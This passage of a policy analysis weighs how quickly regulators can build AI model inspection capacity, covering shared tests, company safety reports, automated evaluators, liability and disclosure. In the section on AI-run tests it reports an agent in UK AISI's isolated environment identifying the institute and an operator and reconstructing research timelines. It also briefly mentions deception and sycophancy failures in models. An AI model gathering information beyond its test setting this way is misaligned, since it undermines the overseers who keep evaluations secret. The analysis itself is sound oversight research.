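Institutes that already have staff and tests can cooperate very quickly. UK AISI and US CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. They called the results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests, including a public benchmark with 41 tasks.

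Agreeing on methods takes longer. The network finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), 20 months after its founding. The guidance covers existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out most of the difficult parts of inspecting a frontier model: red-teaming, most questions about testing agents, studies of how much a model helps people, building new tests and interpreting the results. The members plan to work on agents next.

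In the middle case, sharing tests saves no time by itself because the regulator still has to wait for its staff. Its main benefit is that it lets faster hiring shorten the delay. Before basing a fine on a foreign institute's score, a regulator must be able to explain the test to the company and should be able to repeat it. If every country uses the same tests, they will all miss the same dangers.

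Politics may also interrupt the sharing, as it interrupted UK AISI's access to new American models in September. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A regulator that depends on tests developed elsewhere should at least keep its own copies of them.

### Relying on company reports at first

A regulator that starts by reading companies' own safety reports could reach its first decision in month 19 instead of month 42, allowing six months for the budget, one for document requests and 12 for the case. This would not bring its first evaluation forward. The AI Office has started by reading these reports.

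The drawback is that companies decide what the regulator sees. The Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient. German scientists who checked files on chemicals years later found that more than half failed at least one requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Code of Practice mostly lets companies choose and justify the measures they consider appropriate, so a report can follow the Code and still describe weak tests.

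This is a good way to use the first two years, as long as the regulator also builds its own tests during that time. Otherwise, a parliament that sees a steady flow of reports and requests may conclude that it does not need to pay for inspectors.

### Letting AI systems write and run the tests

AI systems can already do some safety research well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as researchers at Anthropic and reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

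AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it.

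The difference is probably that the agents at Anthropic had a number to improve. Much of a regulator's work, such as writing code for a test, running it hundreds of times and finding errors, also has one. But deciding which danger to test for, and whether a score measures it at all, is closer to choosing between proposals.

If AI halved the work per inspection, 15 evaluators could do the work of 30. That and faster test-building could together save about six months. But people would still have to check the results. NAAIMES recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who use automation are tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

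Using AI agents to help run secret tests also creates a security problem. In 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that helps run secret tests would have access to far more information.

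The best models for the job also come from the companies being inspected. A regulator could have one company's model test another's, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The open-weight model would be safer but several months behind the best models. Either way, a company facing a fine would surely ask whether a human had read the evidence.

### Is the delay inherent or political?

People who consider the delay inherent can point to the shortage of specialists. METR needs 30 people for a fairly narrow set of risks, and the PCAOB lacked inspectors even when it had more money than it could spend. Testing methods are also immature. Ten governments needed 20 months to agree on guidance for the easiest kind of test, and a regulator can't buy a reliable test for loss of control if nobody has invented one.

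But Britain began testing seven months after it announced the money, and published results six months later. So the specialists and methods needed for a modest first evaluation existed in 2023, and there are more of both now.

Those who blame politics for the delays point out that the AI Office's 38 new posts cost only about EUR 3.8 million a year. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but it had fewer than 40 when enforcement began. Member states also tried to limit the Office's powers during the negotiations on the AI Omnibus, as Agence Europe reported in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The British government was also struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to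 lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Money and political will don't remove every limit. UK AISI had both, and its growth still seems to have slowed after it reached about 90 technical staff.

The schedule suggests that both sides are right about different stages. A first evaluation takes 13 months in the fast case and 43 in the slow one. Perhaps the 13 months are unavoidable, and most of the other 30 come from budgets, hiring rules and preparation that started late. The shortage of specialists matters more when going from one evaluation to 20 a year in five risk areas.

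### Could a country do without a new inspector?

Some governments rely mainly on existing agencies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the design of eight approaches but doesn't measure their results. Britain leaves most AI rules to each sector's regulators, while the United States combines the powers of existing agencies with state laws. These bodies already have lawyers, budgets and court experience, so they could start a case years before a new regulator could. They also know how hospitals or banks use AI.

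Existing agencies are well placed to supervise products built on AI, but another body has to examine the underlying models. A banking regulator, for example, has little reason to check whether a model can help someone grow a virus. If every agency tested models, they would also compete for the same few specialists.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can be enforced through existing courts without the state hiring testers. A company knows its own model better than any inspector does, and it would have a strong reason to find problems itself if it had to pay for all the damage. A new EU directive that makes it easier to claim for damage from defective software, including AI, applies from 9 December 2026.

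Liability works best for harms that are moderate and easy to trace. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that damage by an AI agent may result from the model, its tools and its settings together, so it can be hard to establish who caused it. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent the disasters that worry legislators most. Courts normally act after the harm has happened. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats liability as one gap to close alongside model access and independent verification, which seems sensible.

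Mandatory disclosure is the quickest of the three. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, information requests and publicity, with no penalties for companies. Journalists, customers and rival researchers can read what companies publish, so the public gets some oversight without a large agency.

Disclosure works only if someone can tell whether the statements are true. Caputo wants both more transparency and stronger regulators. US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also want more than disclosure. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they proposed a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

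A country could therefore start by requiring disclosure and using existing agencies while it builds an agency that can carry out inspections. Without its own testers, it would have to rely on what companies say about their models' most dangerous abilities.

### If AI progress speeds up in 2027 and 2028

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sharply shortened the group's AI timelines. Its contributors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

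A law adopted in December 2026 would produce results on these dates:

| Case | First evaluation | First contested decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| Middle | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| Slow | July 2030 | July 2032 |

If the forecast is right, even a regulator built on the fast schedule will come too late for the models that matter most. A country with no testers should then spend first on staff on loan and joint evaluations with institutes that are already operating, while it builds its own team.

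UK AISI's measurements of cyber ability imply that the length of cyber task a model can handle grows between 12-fold and 50-fold in 17 months, depending on the computing budget. Tests that a regulator specified at the start of a tender would therefore be far too easy by the time the contractor delivered them. The regulator should first get lasting resources, such as secure computers, trained people and legal access to models, and write the tests as late as possible.

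Hiring sooner also becomes more valuable than hiring more people. The AI Office's roughly 40 new employees will be ready to inspect models between July 2027 and June 2028. Hiring all of them in January 2027 would give the Office its full team up to 11 months earlier. That would help much more than adding another 40 people in 2029, because the time gained falls in the period when the forecasters expect the biggest changes.

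The forecast may well be wrong. If it is, a regulator that prepared for it will have hired its testers a few years before it needed them. Employing 40 testers at the Commission's rates costs about EUR 4 million a year.
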